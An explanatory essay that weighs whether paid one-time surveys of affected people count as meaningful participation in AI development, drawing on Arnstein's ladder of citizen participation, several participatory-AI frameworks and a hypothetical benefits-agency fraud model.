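# Do paid surveys of affected people count as meaningful participation in AI development?

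## A paid one-time survey and what participation could mean

AI developers and researchers often pay people to answer a single questionnaire about AI, then report that the public, or a group that an AI system affects, took part in its development. Critics say this stretches the meaning of "participation". *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) places such surveys at the minimum level of participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) suggests judging any participatory exercise by its empowerment (how far participants shape the process and its result), reciprocity (what they get in return) and reflexivity (how critically the organisers examine their own aims and power). A short questionnaire tends to do poorly on all three.

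The largest AI developers now use surveys for some of their contact with the public. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had 1,000 Americans rank and submit statements about making AI safe. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had agreed to consider the results and respond to them, and CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* uses the word "participated" to describe what these people did. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank chatbot answers, and compared their rankings with its written rules for how its models should behave. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a survey of 51,993 Americans and described its research of this type as a way to get public input.

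Participation had a more demanding meaning when it entered computing. In the late 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs, so they started joint projects with researchers to influence how employers introduced the machines. Participatory design grew out of those projects. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), written from within this tradition, puts mutual learning at its core, in which designers learn how people actually do their work, workers learn what the technology could do, and the two sides develop alternatives together. The aim was democratic as well as practical, and it concerned workers as a group. Birhane and colleagues recount that large US corporations took up participatory design in the 1970s and 80s to make office products better and cheaper. They brought office workers into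 the design process, but those workers did not need to gain anything from it. A survey that helps a company improve a chatbot fits the American version fairly well. It meets almost none of the Scandinavian standard, since respondents never meet the designers or one another.

### How a paid online survey works

In a paid one-time survey, people answer a questionnaire once for a fee and have no further contact with the researchers. Tahaei and colleagues ran one as a pilot in July and August 2023, asking how people see the benefits and risks of AI, and later used it to criticise their own method. They published the questions, the pay and the number of discarded answers, so readers can follow the whole procedure.

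Five experts reviewed the draft survey. The team next discussed it with people who had spent most of their lives in countries the researchers did not know well, and learned, for instance, how much the recognition of indigenous identity matters in Australia. The team then ran two small trials, the first with six people and the second with five.

The team recruited through Prolific, a company whose members sign up to take studies for money and choose among those they are eligible for. The researchers had hoped for 50 people from each of more than 30 countries, but in many countries they could not find enough. They settled on six countries, one per continent: Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited 50 people from each, 300 in total.

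Participants are screened twice, first by the platform and then by the researchers. According to Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, updated in March 2026, the company invites 13% of the applicants on its waiting list and 55% of those pass its onboarding, so about 7% of applicants get in. Each of them has to match a government identity document to a live video selfie. For their study, Tahaei and colleagues asked for adults who were fluent in English, in equal numbers of men and women, with an approval rate of at least 95%. The approval rate reflects how often researchers have accepted a person's earlier submissions. Requiring a high rate is a sensible guard against careless answers, but it also means that people qualify for an opinion survey partly because researchers were satisfied with their previous paid tasks.

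Those who pass see a consent form. In the pilot, the form explained in English the purpose of the study and the intended use of the data, including the plan to publish anonymised answers, and gave an email address for questions. The ethics office at King's College London had approved the study.

The main questions were open-ended. Respondents wrote at least 100 characters on how existing AI systems could benefit them and put them at risk, and retold one story they had heard about a benefit and one about a risk. They described the AI system they would create with a magic wand, said how it might endanger someone, and listed what would make an AI system trustworthy. Questions about work, income, education and ethnicity came near the end so that they would not influence the earlier answers. The average respondent wrote 211 words. Many other surveys use closed questions for preference elicitation,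 asking people to choose, rank or rate options so that their answers can guide a design or train a model. OpenAI's participants, for example, ranked four candidate answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

Two items in the pilot were attention checks, with instructions to select "Excellent" on one and "Rarely" on the other. The researchers removed six responses that failed these checks and another 12 that they judged to be AI-generated or copied from the internet, which left 282. Prolific's guide for researchers, *Who should I reject?*, lists failed attention checks among the valid reasons for rejecting a submission, and members with too many rejections lose their place on the platform. Since the pilot, checking for AI-written answers has become partly automatic. Prolific now offers researchers a tool that detects copy-pasting and switching between browser tabs, and the company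 reports that it catches about four in five AI-assisted responses.

Each person who completed the pilot received $5. The average completion time was 22 minutes, so the average rate was about $13.60 an hour, though someone who took 33 minutes (one standard deviation above the average) earned closer to $9. Prolific requires at least $8 or £6 an hour and recommends £12. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) puts the typical academic offer at up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, so the pilot paid better than most. For $1,500 before platform fees, the researchers got 300 responses from people on six continents within two months. A workshop series could not reach as many people, as widely or as quickly, for that money, which explains much of the popularity of surveys.

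Researchers then replace the individual answers with a summary. The pilot team sorted the open answers into themes, mostly drawn from what people had written, though for the question on trustworthiness it started from a US government framework for AI risk. For closed questions, the summary is a set of percentages or averages, often weighted so that answers from groups underrepresented in the sample count for more. Publication comes last, in this case as a 2024 conference paper, long after the respondents have gone on to other studies.

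### Whose answers they are

All 282 people in the pilot were members of the general public in a loose sense, so their answers could not show what hospital patients, for example, think about a diagnostic model. *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes end users, who use a system for some purpose, from affected individuals and communities, who are affected directly or indirectly and may never interact with it. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, gives the example of policing technology, where the people with the most at stake are usually not the ones operating the product. The general public includes both groups, along with many people whom a given system hardly affects.

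Data workers label images, review disturbing posts or compare model outputs so that developers can train and test their systems. ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million images, became a standard benchmark. Birhane and colleagues report that researchers built it using more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers contributed a great deal to AI, but their task was to check pictures, and nobody asked them what AI should be for. Data work can still be hard to distinguish from answering a survey, because ranking four chatbot answers can be a labelling job or an expression of opinion, depending on who commissions it and why.

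Anthropic's research shows how much the choice of whom to ask can matter. *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with 80,508 Claude users and by design excludes everyone without an account. The company's later survey of Americans included non-users, and it found that 70% of people who do not use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. A developer that listened only to its users would have underestimated how many Americans worried about job loss.

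An experiment on welfare benefits comes closer to the question of affected people. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked a representative sample of 987 Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should decide on benefit claims. The AI was always faster but rejected more valid claims, with the size of each difference varied across 36 combinations. People answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Of the 506 who answered from their own point of view, 21% were claimants, and their scores were on average 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. Because claimants were a minority, the overall average is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 from the claimants'. A welfare system calibrated to the overall average would therefore mostly reflect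 the preferences of people who do not depend on it.

The results give some reason to doubt that non-claimants could speak for claimants. In a British sample of 1,462 people, split almost evenly between the two groups, non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, even with a small bonus for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. The gaps are modest, and in the American sample the difference between the groups ranged from almost nothing to about 13 points depending on the combination. But they run in a consistent direction, and sympathy for claimants did not close them.

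The study also shows the value of surveys, since a paid one-time survey revealed that claimants disagree with the majority and that the majority does not realise it. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports recruiting these respondents on Prolific and paying them £1.60 each.

### Three questions about one survey

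Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for fraud checks, and researchers pay 600 claimants £5 each to answer 15 minutes of questions about it. That is £20 an hour, well above what Prolific recommends, and £3,000 in total for 150 hours of people's time. The agency's caseworkers use the model, but it directly affects the claimants, since a wrong flag can delay the money they live on. This is a good survey by the standards of paid surveys, so it is a fair test of whether they can count as meaningful participation.

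How much the claimants influenced the agency is a factual question, at least in principle. One could answer it by comparing what the agency planned before the survey with what it did afterwards, including whether it changed the score at which the model flags a claim, dropped some of the data the model uses, or reconsidered having the model at all. The influence could range from none to a good deal. Surveys can affect decisions, as when OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its 2025 respondents' rankings pointed to, postponed others and rejected the rest.

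Whether that influence is enough depends on what the agency is deciding, and people can disagree about it even if they agree on how far the survey changed the agency's plans. If the agency wants to know which version of a letter claimants understand, 600 answers may be all it needs, and few people would demand a seat on a committee to settle the wording. Claimants have a stronger case for more say when the agency decides how many honest claimants the model may wrongly flag, because each mistake harms one of them.

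Birhane and colleagues observe that there is no agreed minimum standard among researchers for calling something participatory, but they do insist on one condition: "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating." The 600 claimants would seem to meet it, since they read a consent form and agreed, provided that the form told them what the agency would use their answers for. A stricter definition would count only arrangements in which claimants share the decision. Tahaei and colleagues are less strict than their title suggests. They place surveys at the minimum level of participation, which grants that surveys are participation of some sort, and they write that they do not want to discourage their use entirely.

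Calling a survey participation matters because the name can give an organisation legitimacy. OpenAI states that a key goal of its exercise was to increase the legitimacy of how it shapes its models, and concedes that a heavily automated process may not provide enough. Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation presents weak or extractive involvement as participation to gain that legitimacy. The benefits agency could avoid the charge by announcing only that 600 claimants had answered a questionnaire, which would be true whatever it did next. If it announced that claimants had helped to design the fraud model, it would have to show what had changed in the model because of them.

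## Why Arnstein's ladder ranks attitude surveys as tokenism

The complaint that surveys are a poor kind of participation is decades old. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted the ways American officials involved poor residents in public programmes into eight rungs. She put attitude surveys on the fourth rung, in a group she called tokenism. Her article remains a standard reference, with 35,444 citations on Google Scholar by February 2025 (Bailey and Grossardt, *The Arnstein Gap*, 2025).

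Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme of the late 1960s that paid cities to improve their poorest neighbourhoods. The law behind it required "widespread citizen participation" but, according to Kline and Le Gates's *Citizen Participation in the Model Cities Program* (1971), mentioned the residents' role nowhere else. This left cities free to call almost anything participation. The American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation* traces the ladder to a technical bulletin that Arnstein and her colleagues wrote for the programme after observing it and interviewing its local directors.

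Arnstein defined citizen participation as "a categorical term for citizen power". She meant a redistribution of power that lets people excluded from politics and the economy help to set goals, allocate tax money and run programmes. Under this definition, any process that does not redistribute power ranks low on her ladder.

| Rung | Band | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern a programme or an institution |
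| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents have the dominant say over a particular plan |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials negotiate and share decisions |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, sometimes from a few seats on a board, and officials decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions through attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings |
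| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about plans, usually with no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials try to "cure" residents instead of improving their conditions |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials seat residents on powerless committees to win their support |

Surveys belong to consultation, the fourth rung from the bottom of Arnstein's ladder. She did not count the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation, so informing is the only form of participation ranked below consultation. She acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials were as united as the ladder made them look.

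### Consultation on its own

Her case against consultation comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- Participation means having the power to affect the outcome of a decision.
- People whom officials only consult can state their views but cannot make anyone act on them.
- Officials can therefore collect the views, cite the exercise as evidence of involvement, and do what they had planned to do anyway.
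- Consultation on its own is therefore a token of participation.

Arnstein wrote that inviting people's opinions "can be a legitimate step toward their full participation", and she called it a sham only where officials did not combine it with anything stronger. Her criticism therefore applies to a survey that is the public's only involvement, but not to one that opens a negotiation.

Arnstein was less clear about how much assurance would be enough, because she used two standards. She complained that consultation offers no assurance that officials will take people's concerns into account, but also that people on the tokenism rungs cannot ensure that the powerful will heed them. OpenAI's agreement to consider and answer the results of CIP's 2023 exercise partly meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one, since the company could have considered every statement and rejected them all.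 OpenAI's 2025 exercise did lead to changes, but the company chose which ones to make. That resembles what Arnstein called placation, in which the powerful keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible.

Two of Arnstein's cases show how much consultation can vary. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called a meeting of about 300 residents to discuss a grant proposal that the officials had already written. When residents asked why they hadn't helped write it, the director of the local anti-poverty agency said they would be deeply involved once the money came. He also told them that the meeting was an example of "participation in planning", and he took a show of hands for and against each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. A questionnaire can produce the same meaningless majority if it asks about benefits without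 mentioning what they would cost or replace.

Planners in Denver assumed that residents overcharged by local shopkeepers "badly needed consumer education". The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and often ran the only place nearby to cash a welfare or salary cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to create credit institutions instead of an education programme. Arnstein classed this as consultation too, so she plainly thought consultation could change a plan. But the residents changed this one by rejecting the planners' assumption. A closed questionnaire on what consumer education should cover would have produced a ranking of topics and given residents no way to reject the assumption. Open questions, like most of those in the pilot by Tahaei and colleagues, at least allow such an objection.

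### Playgrounds and a fee for answering

Arnstein complained that researchers questioned residents of poor neighbourhoods so often that people counted the surveys per week. One woman said "nothing ever happens with those damned questions", except that the interviewer earned $3 an hour and her own washing went undone. Arnstein reported that residents in some communities were so annoyed that they demanded a fee for research interviews.

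Paid online surveys meet that demand, whatever one thinks of the rates. Payment compensates the woman for the time she lost from her washing, but it doesn't address her other complaint, that nothing ever happens. A paid survey therefore ranks the same as an unpaid one on Arnstein's ladder.

She also doubted that surveys measured opinion well when officials used them without other input. Survey after survey had found that poor housewives most wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds where young children could play safely. Arnstein wrote that most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and had assumed they were more likely to get something useful if they asked for something small. They might not have ranked playgrounds so high if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

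This objection applies even when officials act on the answers. An official who followed the survey would have built playgrounds for women who might have preferred health insurance. Arnstein's evidence is thin, because she gave no figures and could only guess what better-informed mothers would have chosen. Still, the objection plausibly describes how people answer when they expect little, and survey designers can address it by describing the alternatives and what each would cost.

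They then choose which alternatives to list, and that choice is itself a form of power. Bailey and Grossardt describe how a researcher named Wood tried to use Arnstein's ladder to survey people about a streetcar project in Kansas City. City officials asked him to remove the lower half of the ladder so that participants would not get the idea that their government could be less than democratic. When he refused, they told him he could not run a survey at their public meetings without the city's approval. Without the lower rungs, the results could not have shown that anyone felt manipulated.

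### Influence and approval

Archon Fung, a professor of public policy at Harvard, argues in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) that the ladder combines a scale of how much influence people have with approval of their having more. But a consultative role suits some decisions better than citizen control does. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, similarly observes that the names of the lower bands brand five of the eight rungs as illegitimate. In *The end of Tokenism*, a speech that the Consultation Institute published, Jones blames the "tokenism" label for regular calls to abandon consultation, though people who run consultations have an obvious interest in the matter.

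Fung cites the philosopher John Dewey, who said that the person wearing a shoe knows better than the shoemaker where it pinches. If officials need the public for that kind of knowledge, people only have to complain, and a survey is a cheap way to collect many people's complaints.

Instead of ranking participation on a ladder, Fung describes any form of it by who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority they have. In a typical paid online survey, the participants are volunteers screened by a company, who express preferences without discussing them and have at most an advisory role. Whether these features are strengths or weaknesses depends on the problem the survey is meant to solve.

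The best reply to Fung comes from his own account of which designs suit which problems. He holds that a forum needs no formal power when officials have merely misread the public, but his examples are deliberative polls and study circles, which give participants background material and time to talk. He is much closer to Arnstein when policy is unjust because some groups are too weak or too badly organised to influence it. He writes that bodies that only advise are "typically ignored" in such cases, and that citizens need direct authority if they are to replace unjust decision-makers. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, open assemblies took over decisions about the city's capital budget, and the share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%. Fung also accepts that popular pressure on officials can advance justice, and a published survey could add to that pressure.

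Arnstein was writing about mostly poor and often black residents whom city governments had long neglected, so her ranking has more force for claimants whom a fraud model may wrongly flag than for internet users comparing chatbot answers. She also did not think that more control was always better. She listed arguments against community control, including higher costs and opportunistic leaders, and wrote that they were "not to be taken lightly".

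Bailey and Grossardt have asked people which rung they want. Since 2005 they have collected more than 8,000 responses in 24 countries, mostly by showing the ladder at public meetings and professional forums and taking an anonymous vote. More than 96% chose partnership. Almost nobody chose citizen control, which supports Fung's view that the top of the ladder is not everyone's ideal, but few chose consultation either. The respondents had come to meetings about planning or related fields, so they probably cared more about participation than most people do, and the unflattering names of the lower rungs may have put them off. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a random benefit claimant would want. It also comes from quick polls, so it is hard to use as evidence that quick polls are worthless.

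### Knowledge and taking part for its own sake

Other critics object to measuring participation by power alone. In *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, Tritter and McCallum (2006) studied how health services in five countries involve their users. They argue that the ladder leaves out the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals have, and that for some patients taking part may itself be a goal. For example, a scale of control cannot show whether a doctor learned from a patient how a treatment affects daily life, or whether the patient learned from the doctor how the drug works.

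*Conceptualising Inclusion and Participation in the Promotion of Healthy Lifestyles* adds the criticism that ladders put an unfair burden of responsibility on participants. Arnstein's own examples support this. In Providence, Rhode Island, almost all the elected residents at one planning meeting were attending three to five meetings a week. They still approved four playgrounds for the white half of the neighbourhood and two for the black half, after an official gave a technical explanation that most of them did not understand. Arnstein used the meeting to illustrate informing, one rung below a survey. A twenty-minute survey would have taken those residents far less time and left them no worse off.

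Arnstein's defenders can answer that power determines whose knowledge gets used. The Denver residents knew something the planners did not, and it affected the decision because the planners were willing to listen. If the planners had been unwilling, the residents would have known just as much, but the city would have paid for consumer education. Varwell (2022), in *A Literature Review of Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, reviewed 69 works that use, adapt or criticise the ladder and concluded that it still has value for discussions of partnership, with power at the centre. Varwell is a sympathetic reviewer who admits to drawing inspiration from Arnstein.

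The argument that taking part is valuable in itself gives paid surveys little support. People in patient groups and workshops meet others and may learn something, but someone who answers questions alone for £5 gets much less of that. The argument about knowledge supports surveys more. Dong and colleagues found that people who do not claim benefits overestimate how far claimants accept AI, which a committee with two or three claimants could hardly have measured.

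### One questionnaire on different rungs

Attitude surveys are on the fourth rung because of how officials used them in the 1960s, and the same questionnaire could belong on a higher rung. If the benefits agency surveys 600 claimants about its fraud model without promising to act on the answers, that is consultation, however good the questions are. The survey would be part of a partnership if an organisation of claimants commissioned it and used the results to negotiate with the agency over the model's error rate.

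Paid surveys seldom leave respondents in a position to negotiate. Arnstein thought that partnership worked best where residents had an organised base, leaders who answered to it, and money to pay those leaders and hire experts. Philadelphia's Model Cities residents had all of these. Their council held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, paid its leaders $7 a meeting and employed its own planners. Respondents whom a platform recruits one by one have no comparable organisation, leaders or budget.

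Even in Philadelphia the guarantee was incomplete. Arnstein credited the residents' council with a veto over plans before they reached the city council, but Kline and Le Gates describe a contract under which the mayor made the final decision if mediation failed. The Nixon administration later gave mayors and city councils "ultimate responsibility" for the programme everywhere and limited how many board members residents could choose for new development corporations. It would be unfair to fault a survey for lacking a guarantee that the partnership also lacked. But the residents' council could fight back, and took its case to a federal appeals court.

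The agency's 600 claimants could not easily do the same, and surveys deserve their low rank on the ladder for this reason. The low rank does not mean that the claimants' answers are wrong, that the agency will ignore them, or that every decision calls for a stronger form of participation. The agency could give them some of the missing assurance in advance, for example by publicly committing to suspend the model if most of them found its error rate unacceptable, though the agency would still have written the question.

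## Where frameworks for AI place a paid survey

Arnstein ranked ways of involving residents in city programmes. Since 2020, researchers have written frameworks specifically for AI, and Tahaei and colleagues use two of them to classify surveys. They argue that surveys "most likely" fall under participation as work and as consultation, because surveys are often paid, one-time transactions. They call these categories "the minimum level of participation in both frameworks".

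*Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply the data or labour that a system runs on. In participation as consultation, designers ask for views in short, separate episodes. In participation as justice, designers and affected people form a long-term partnership. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses four modes, in which designers consult people, include them in discussing the options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process.

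The review of 44 papers by Tahaei and colleagues provides stronger evidence that surveys are one-time than that they are paid. Most of the studies collected answers once, and only one paper reported several rounds of a survey. But 35 papers did not report whether respondents received any money and two reported that they received none, so at most seven reported paying them. Payment was probably more common than that, since 11 studies recruited through market research agencies and eight through online platforms such as Prolific.

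The phrase "both frameworks" also combines two different claims. For the scheme by Sloane and colleagues, the claim is that a paid survey is work, consultation or a mixture of the two, and that nothing ranks lower. The scheme by Delgado and colleagues has no mode called work, so the claim is only that a survey consults people and that consulting is the lowest mode. This second claim is easier to defend.

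### Payment does not make a survey work

Sloane and colleagues describe work, consultation and justice as "kinds" of participation and give separate advice on each. Developers who benefit from people's work should ask for consent, let people opt out and offer to pay them. Consultation should fit its context, and participation as justice should be genuine and long-term. Sloane and colleagues plainly think justice is the most ambitious of the three, but they do not say that every project should progress from one kind to the next. They accept that short-term participation may sometimes be the "most feasible and desired version".

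Other researchers have also treated the scheme as a list of types. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how 37 AI projects recruited participants. They used Sloane and colleagues' categories to make sure the projects were varied, but used Delgado and colleagues' modes to grade how much each project empowered people.

Many of the examples of work that Sloane and colleagues give are by-products of other activities. People help to train and improve models when they post photographs online, follow directions on Google Maps or solve a reCAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. This work is unconscious with Google Maps and more conscious with a reCAPTCHA. Sloane and colleagues also count the hidden workers who transcribe receipts for apps that claim to use AI. They write that all this work often happens without consent or acknowledgement,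 and that nobody pays for it.

A paid survey with a consent form is nearly the opposite, because the 600 claimants in the fraud model example know they are answering questions about it, have agreed to do so, and get £5 each. But in 2022 Sloane and colleagues added a case closer to a survey. Google sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from people in minority groups, who signed consent forms in exchange for nominal rewards. Sloane and colleagues still treat this as work, noting that people in such schemes often receive partial or deceptive information and have little power over the terms of their participation. An honest survey avoids the deception but gives the claimants no more control over the terms. They can decline to answer, but they cannot rewrite a question or decide what the agency does with the results.

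A survey can therefore resemble work, but not because it is paid. Most of the work that Sloane and colleagues describe is unpaid, and they recommend payment as part of the remedy. An agency that explains its purpose, accepts refusals and pays £20 an hour has done much of what they ask, so it would be odd to count the payment against it.

How the answers are used is a better test. If the claimants marked the suspicious cases among 20 invented histories and the agency trained its model on their marks, they would be labelling data, whatever the consent form called it. If officials instead used the claimants' opinions about wrong flags to reconsider the score at which the model flags a claim, the answers would inform a decision without becoming part of the system.

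### A short consultation, on one side of a divide

Consultation fits the claimants' survey better. Sloane and colleagues give examples in which architects, city planners, foundations and companies consult people through workshops, hackathons and online platforms for collecting ideas. They do not list questionnaires, but they describe consultation as "episodic" and "short-term". A 15-minute survey is both, and the agency makes no commitment to involve the claimants again.

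A paid survey reaches more people than the consultation these frameworks describe, but in some respects it is weaker. At a planning workshop, experts can work with residents to find out what a particular place needs. A claimant who thinks a survey question misses the point has nobody to discuss it with and can at best write a comment in a box.

Sloane and colleagues ask that consultation gather "the right information from the right people". Surveys vary considerably in how well they do this. The pilot by Tahaei and colleagues asked the general public in six countries about AI systems of any kind, so it had almost no specific context. The claimants' survey concerns one model and goes to the people that model can flag.

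The scheme does contain one clear division. Sloane and colleagues describe both work and consultation as "designing for" people, and associate justice with "designing with" them. A paid survey is "designing for" people whether one calls it work or consultation, so Tahaei and colleagues can reasonably put both categories below justice.

Justice is a very demanding category. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) said that it required ongoing relationships based on mutual benefit, reciprocity and equity. The 2022 version instead described it as a partnership with people who want to address the structural causes of harm, for example by creating ways to seek redress. A fair fee could provide some mutual benefit, but a survey offers neither an ongoing relationship nor redress. Both versions also said that "design justice" is almost an oxymoron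 in a company. If that is right, a company that held workshops with the same people for two years might still fail to reach justice. Below justice, the scheme cannot show that those workshops involved people more than a questionnaire would have.

### One survey and four dimensions

Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions, from user-centred design to theories of democracy, and order their modes of participation by how much power people have over decisions, as Arnstein's ladder does. Consulting is the lowest mode. Their example is having people rank policies, and a survey of preferences is almost a textbook case. People who discuss a set of predefined policies are included, and those who create candidate designs with the designers are collaborating. Owning, which Delgado and colleagues call the most substantive form, means shaping the procedure as well as deciding the outcome. *Scenarios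 in Computing Research* (2025), a review of studies that use imagined futures to explore technology, also treats the modes as levels, numbered from 1 to 4, and puts 21 of 59 works at Level 1, consult.

Delgado and colleagues plot the modes on a grid against four dimensions: why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form participation takes. A single survey can do better on one dimension than on another.

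Reasons for wanting participation can be instrumental, such as a better product or more legitimacy for its designers, or normative, because people affected by a system ought to have a say in it. The agency could send out the same questionnaire for either reason, so the questionnaire alone cannot show where the survey falls on this dimension. The framework associates improving people's experience of a system, or matching it to their preferences, with consultation and inclusion, and contrasts both aims with letting people shape the system's scope and purpose. An agency that wanted claimants to help decide what the model was for would be further along the spectrum than one that only wanted clearer letters.

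The subject could also range from those letters to whether the agency should have a fraud model at all, and the agency could put even the larger question in a survey. In participatory design, though, deciding which questions are open is often the main thing that designers and participants do together, while in polls technical experts often choose the alternatives beforehand. The agency could therefore survey claimants about the most important decision on the model without giving them any say in which decisions the survey covered.

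The survey does best on who is involved. Participatory design focuses on the people a design affects, often marginalized people, and every respondent is a claimant. A series of workshops with a dozen caseworkers would be a richer form of participation but would include no claimants. However, the agency chose the respondents, and claimants could not choose their own representatives.

The survey is weakest on the dimension of form. Claimants state their preferences separately, and scholars of deliberation object that this ignores how people learn and change their minds. Unless the questionnaire explained that a lower rate of wrong flags might let more fraud through, a respondent who didn't know this would have little chance to learn it in 15 minutes.

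Delgado and colleagues call their scheme descriptive. They write that ownership is not necessarily the right goal for every participatory project, and that they do not want to evaluate projects purely by mode. But the order of the modes is not neutral, because they also call ownership the most substantive form and want to show how far a project gives people real agency. Tahaei and colleagues can fairly cite the scheme to support the claim that consulting gives people the least control, but they would need a further argument to show that the survey gives claimants too little control for the decision at hand.

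The scheme also gives no reason to rank a survey low because people answer it only once. In a referendum, people answer one question on one day, and the result can bind a government. The claimants lack control over what happens after they answer. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, an earlier version of the work, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) included power as a fifth question that applied to each of the other four. They reported an objection from participatory design that when researchers poll people and add up their preferences, the researchers keep the power to turn those preferences into design decisions. They would still keep it if they surveyed the same 600 claimants every year.

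### Data labelling above surveys or below them

If surveys really were the minimum, one would expect frameworks to agree on what is higher. Two of them disagree about data labelling.

Birhane and colleagues sort participation by its aim into three overlapping modes. The first is meant to improve an algorithm's performance, for example when people label or clean data. The second is meant to improve the design process, and includes surveys, user feedback and focus groups. In the third, collective exploration, a community organises a project around its own needs and can decide that the project should not exist. They write that this third mode is rare in AI.

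"Power to the People? Opportunities and Challenges for Participatory AI" describes participation for process improvement, such as a survey about a product, as more reciprocal than participation for algorithmic improvement, such as labeling data. People who label data often do not see the larger system or learn how their labels affected it, and they may get no net benefit from the work. A product survey at least aims at mutual benefit, because customers for whom the product works badly can say so and may get a better one. The designers still set the boundaries of the participation, and respondents cannot challenge those boundaries.

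On this account, a paid survey is above the minimum level. But the middle mode also includes co-design and participatory design, so it covers both a 15-minute questionnaire and the Scandinavian workplace projects. We therefore can't infer much about participants' influence from a survey's place in this mode. A survey can also fall outside the mode because of its aim, for example if a company collected the answers to train its model.

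*Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, written by Berditchevskaia, Peach and Malliaraki in 2021 for the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes four levels of participation and places surveys in the lowest, consultation. Consultation takes place outside the core development of the AI, with no guarantee that it will affect the design. The next level, contribution, means completing a task that development needs, such as labelling data. In collaboration, people are involved at several points, and in co-creation they help to start and oversee the whole project.

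Birhane and colleagues consider what participants get back, while the Nesta levels mainly track how close participants come to building the system. Someone who labels images is closer to the model than someone who answers a questionnaire, but doesn't necessarily have more say. Nesta acknowledges that, on the surface, its levels show little about whether participation changes who holds power.

After Hurricane Dorian struck the Bahamas in 2019, volunteer emergency responders checked the labels that an AI system had given to social media images of damage. Their corrections revealed common errors, such as those with photographs taken in poor light, and produced data for retraining the system. Nesta classes this as contribution. In Project Jetson, a United Nations team that wanted to predict where refugees would arrive interviewed and observed Somali refugee communities. The team learned that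 the market price of goats correlated with displacement and made it a core input to the model. Nesta classes this as only consultation, yet the refugees changed the model's inputs, while the emergency responders corrected the output of the image-labelling system.

The goat example is better evidence for consultation than for questionnaires. The team had not expected goat prices to matter, so it could hardly have listed them as an answer in a closed survey, though an open question might have brought them up. The refugees may also not have realised that their remarks would shape an algorithm, since the authors warn that this can happen in such consultations. Birhane and colleagues insist that people must know they are participating, so they would not consider influence alone enough.

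The Nesta paper also gives reason not to rank participation low just because it is paid. It separates the routine use of paid crowdworkers from participatory AI, which aims to improve a tool for the people who use it or live with its decisions. But it describes the boundary as unclear, because projects with deep community involvement sometimes pay local people for their expertise. It adds that participation at any of the four levels can be meaningful if people's contributions can shape how the technology develops.

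### Scales that start with informing

Public bodies and policy institutes tend to use scales that begin one step lower, with informing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) adapts Arnstein's ladder to decisions about data, using more than 100 case studies. The adapted ladder has five steps: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. The report lists surveys and research on public attitudes under consult.

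At each step, the organisation makes a promise to the public. At the consult step, it promises to listen, acknowledge people's concerns and tell them how their input influenced the result. Many organisations that run paid surveys do not keep the last part of this promise. Tahaei and colleagues report that Prolific's messaging feature is meant for problems with answers or payments, and that respondents who want the results have to search for them. A survey without feedback doesn't fit the inform step either, because in that step information flows from the organisation to the public. If the benefits agency collected 600 answers and published nothing, it would not meet the Ada Lovelace Institute's definition of consulting. The agency could correct this cheaply by writing to the respondents.

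The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), produced with staff at the UK Ministry of Justice, describes four degrees of participation: inform, consult, partner and empower. It places online surveys under consult and rates participants' agency as "LOW" because they supply information under "narrow, highly controlled conditions". It also rates agency under inform as low. According to the booklet, the right degree should be chosen separately for each project and stakeholder group.

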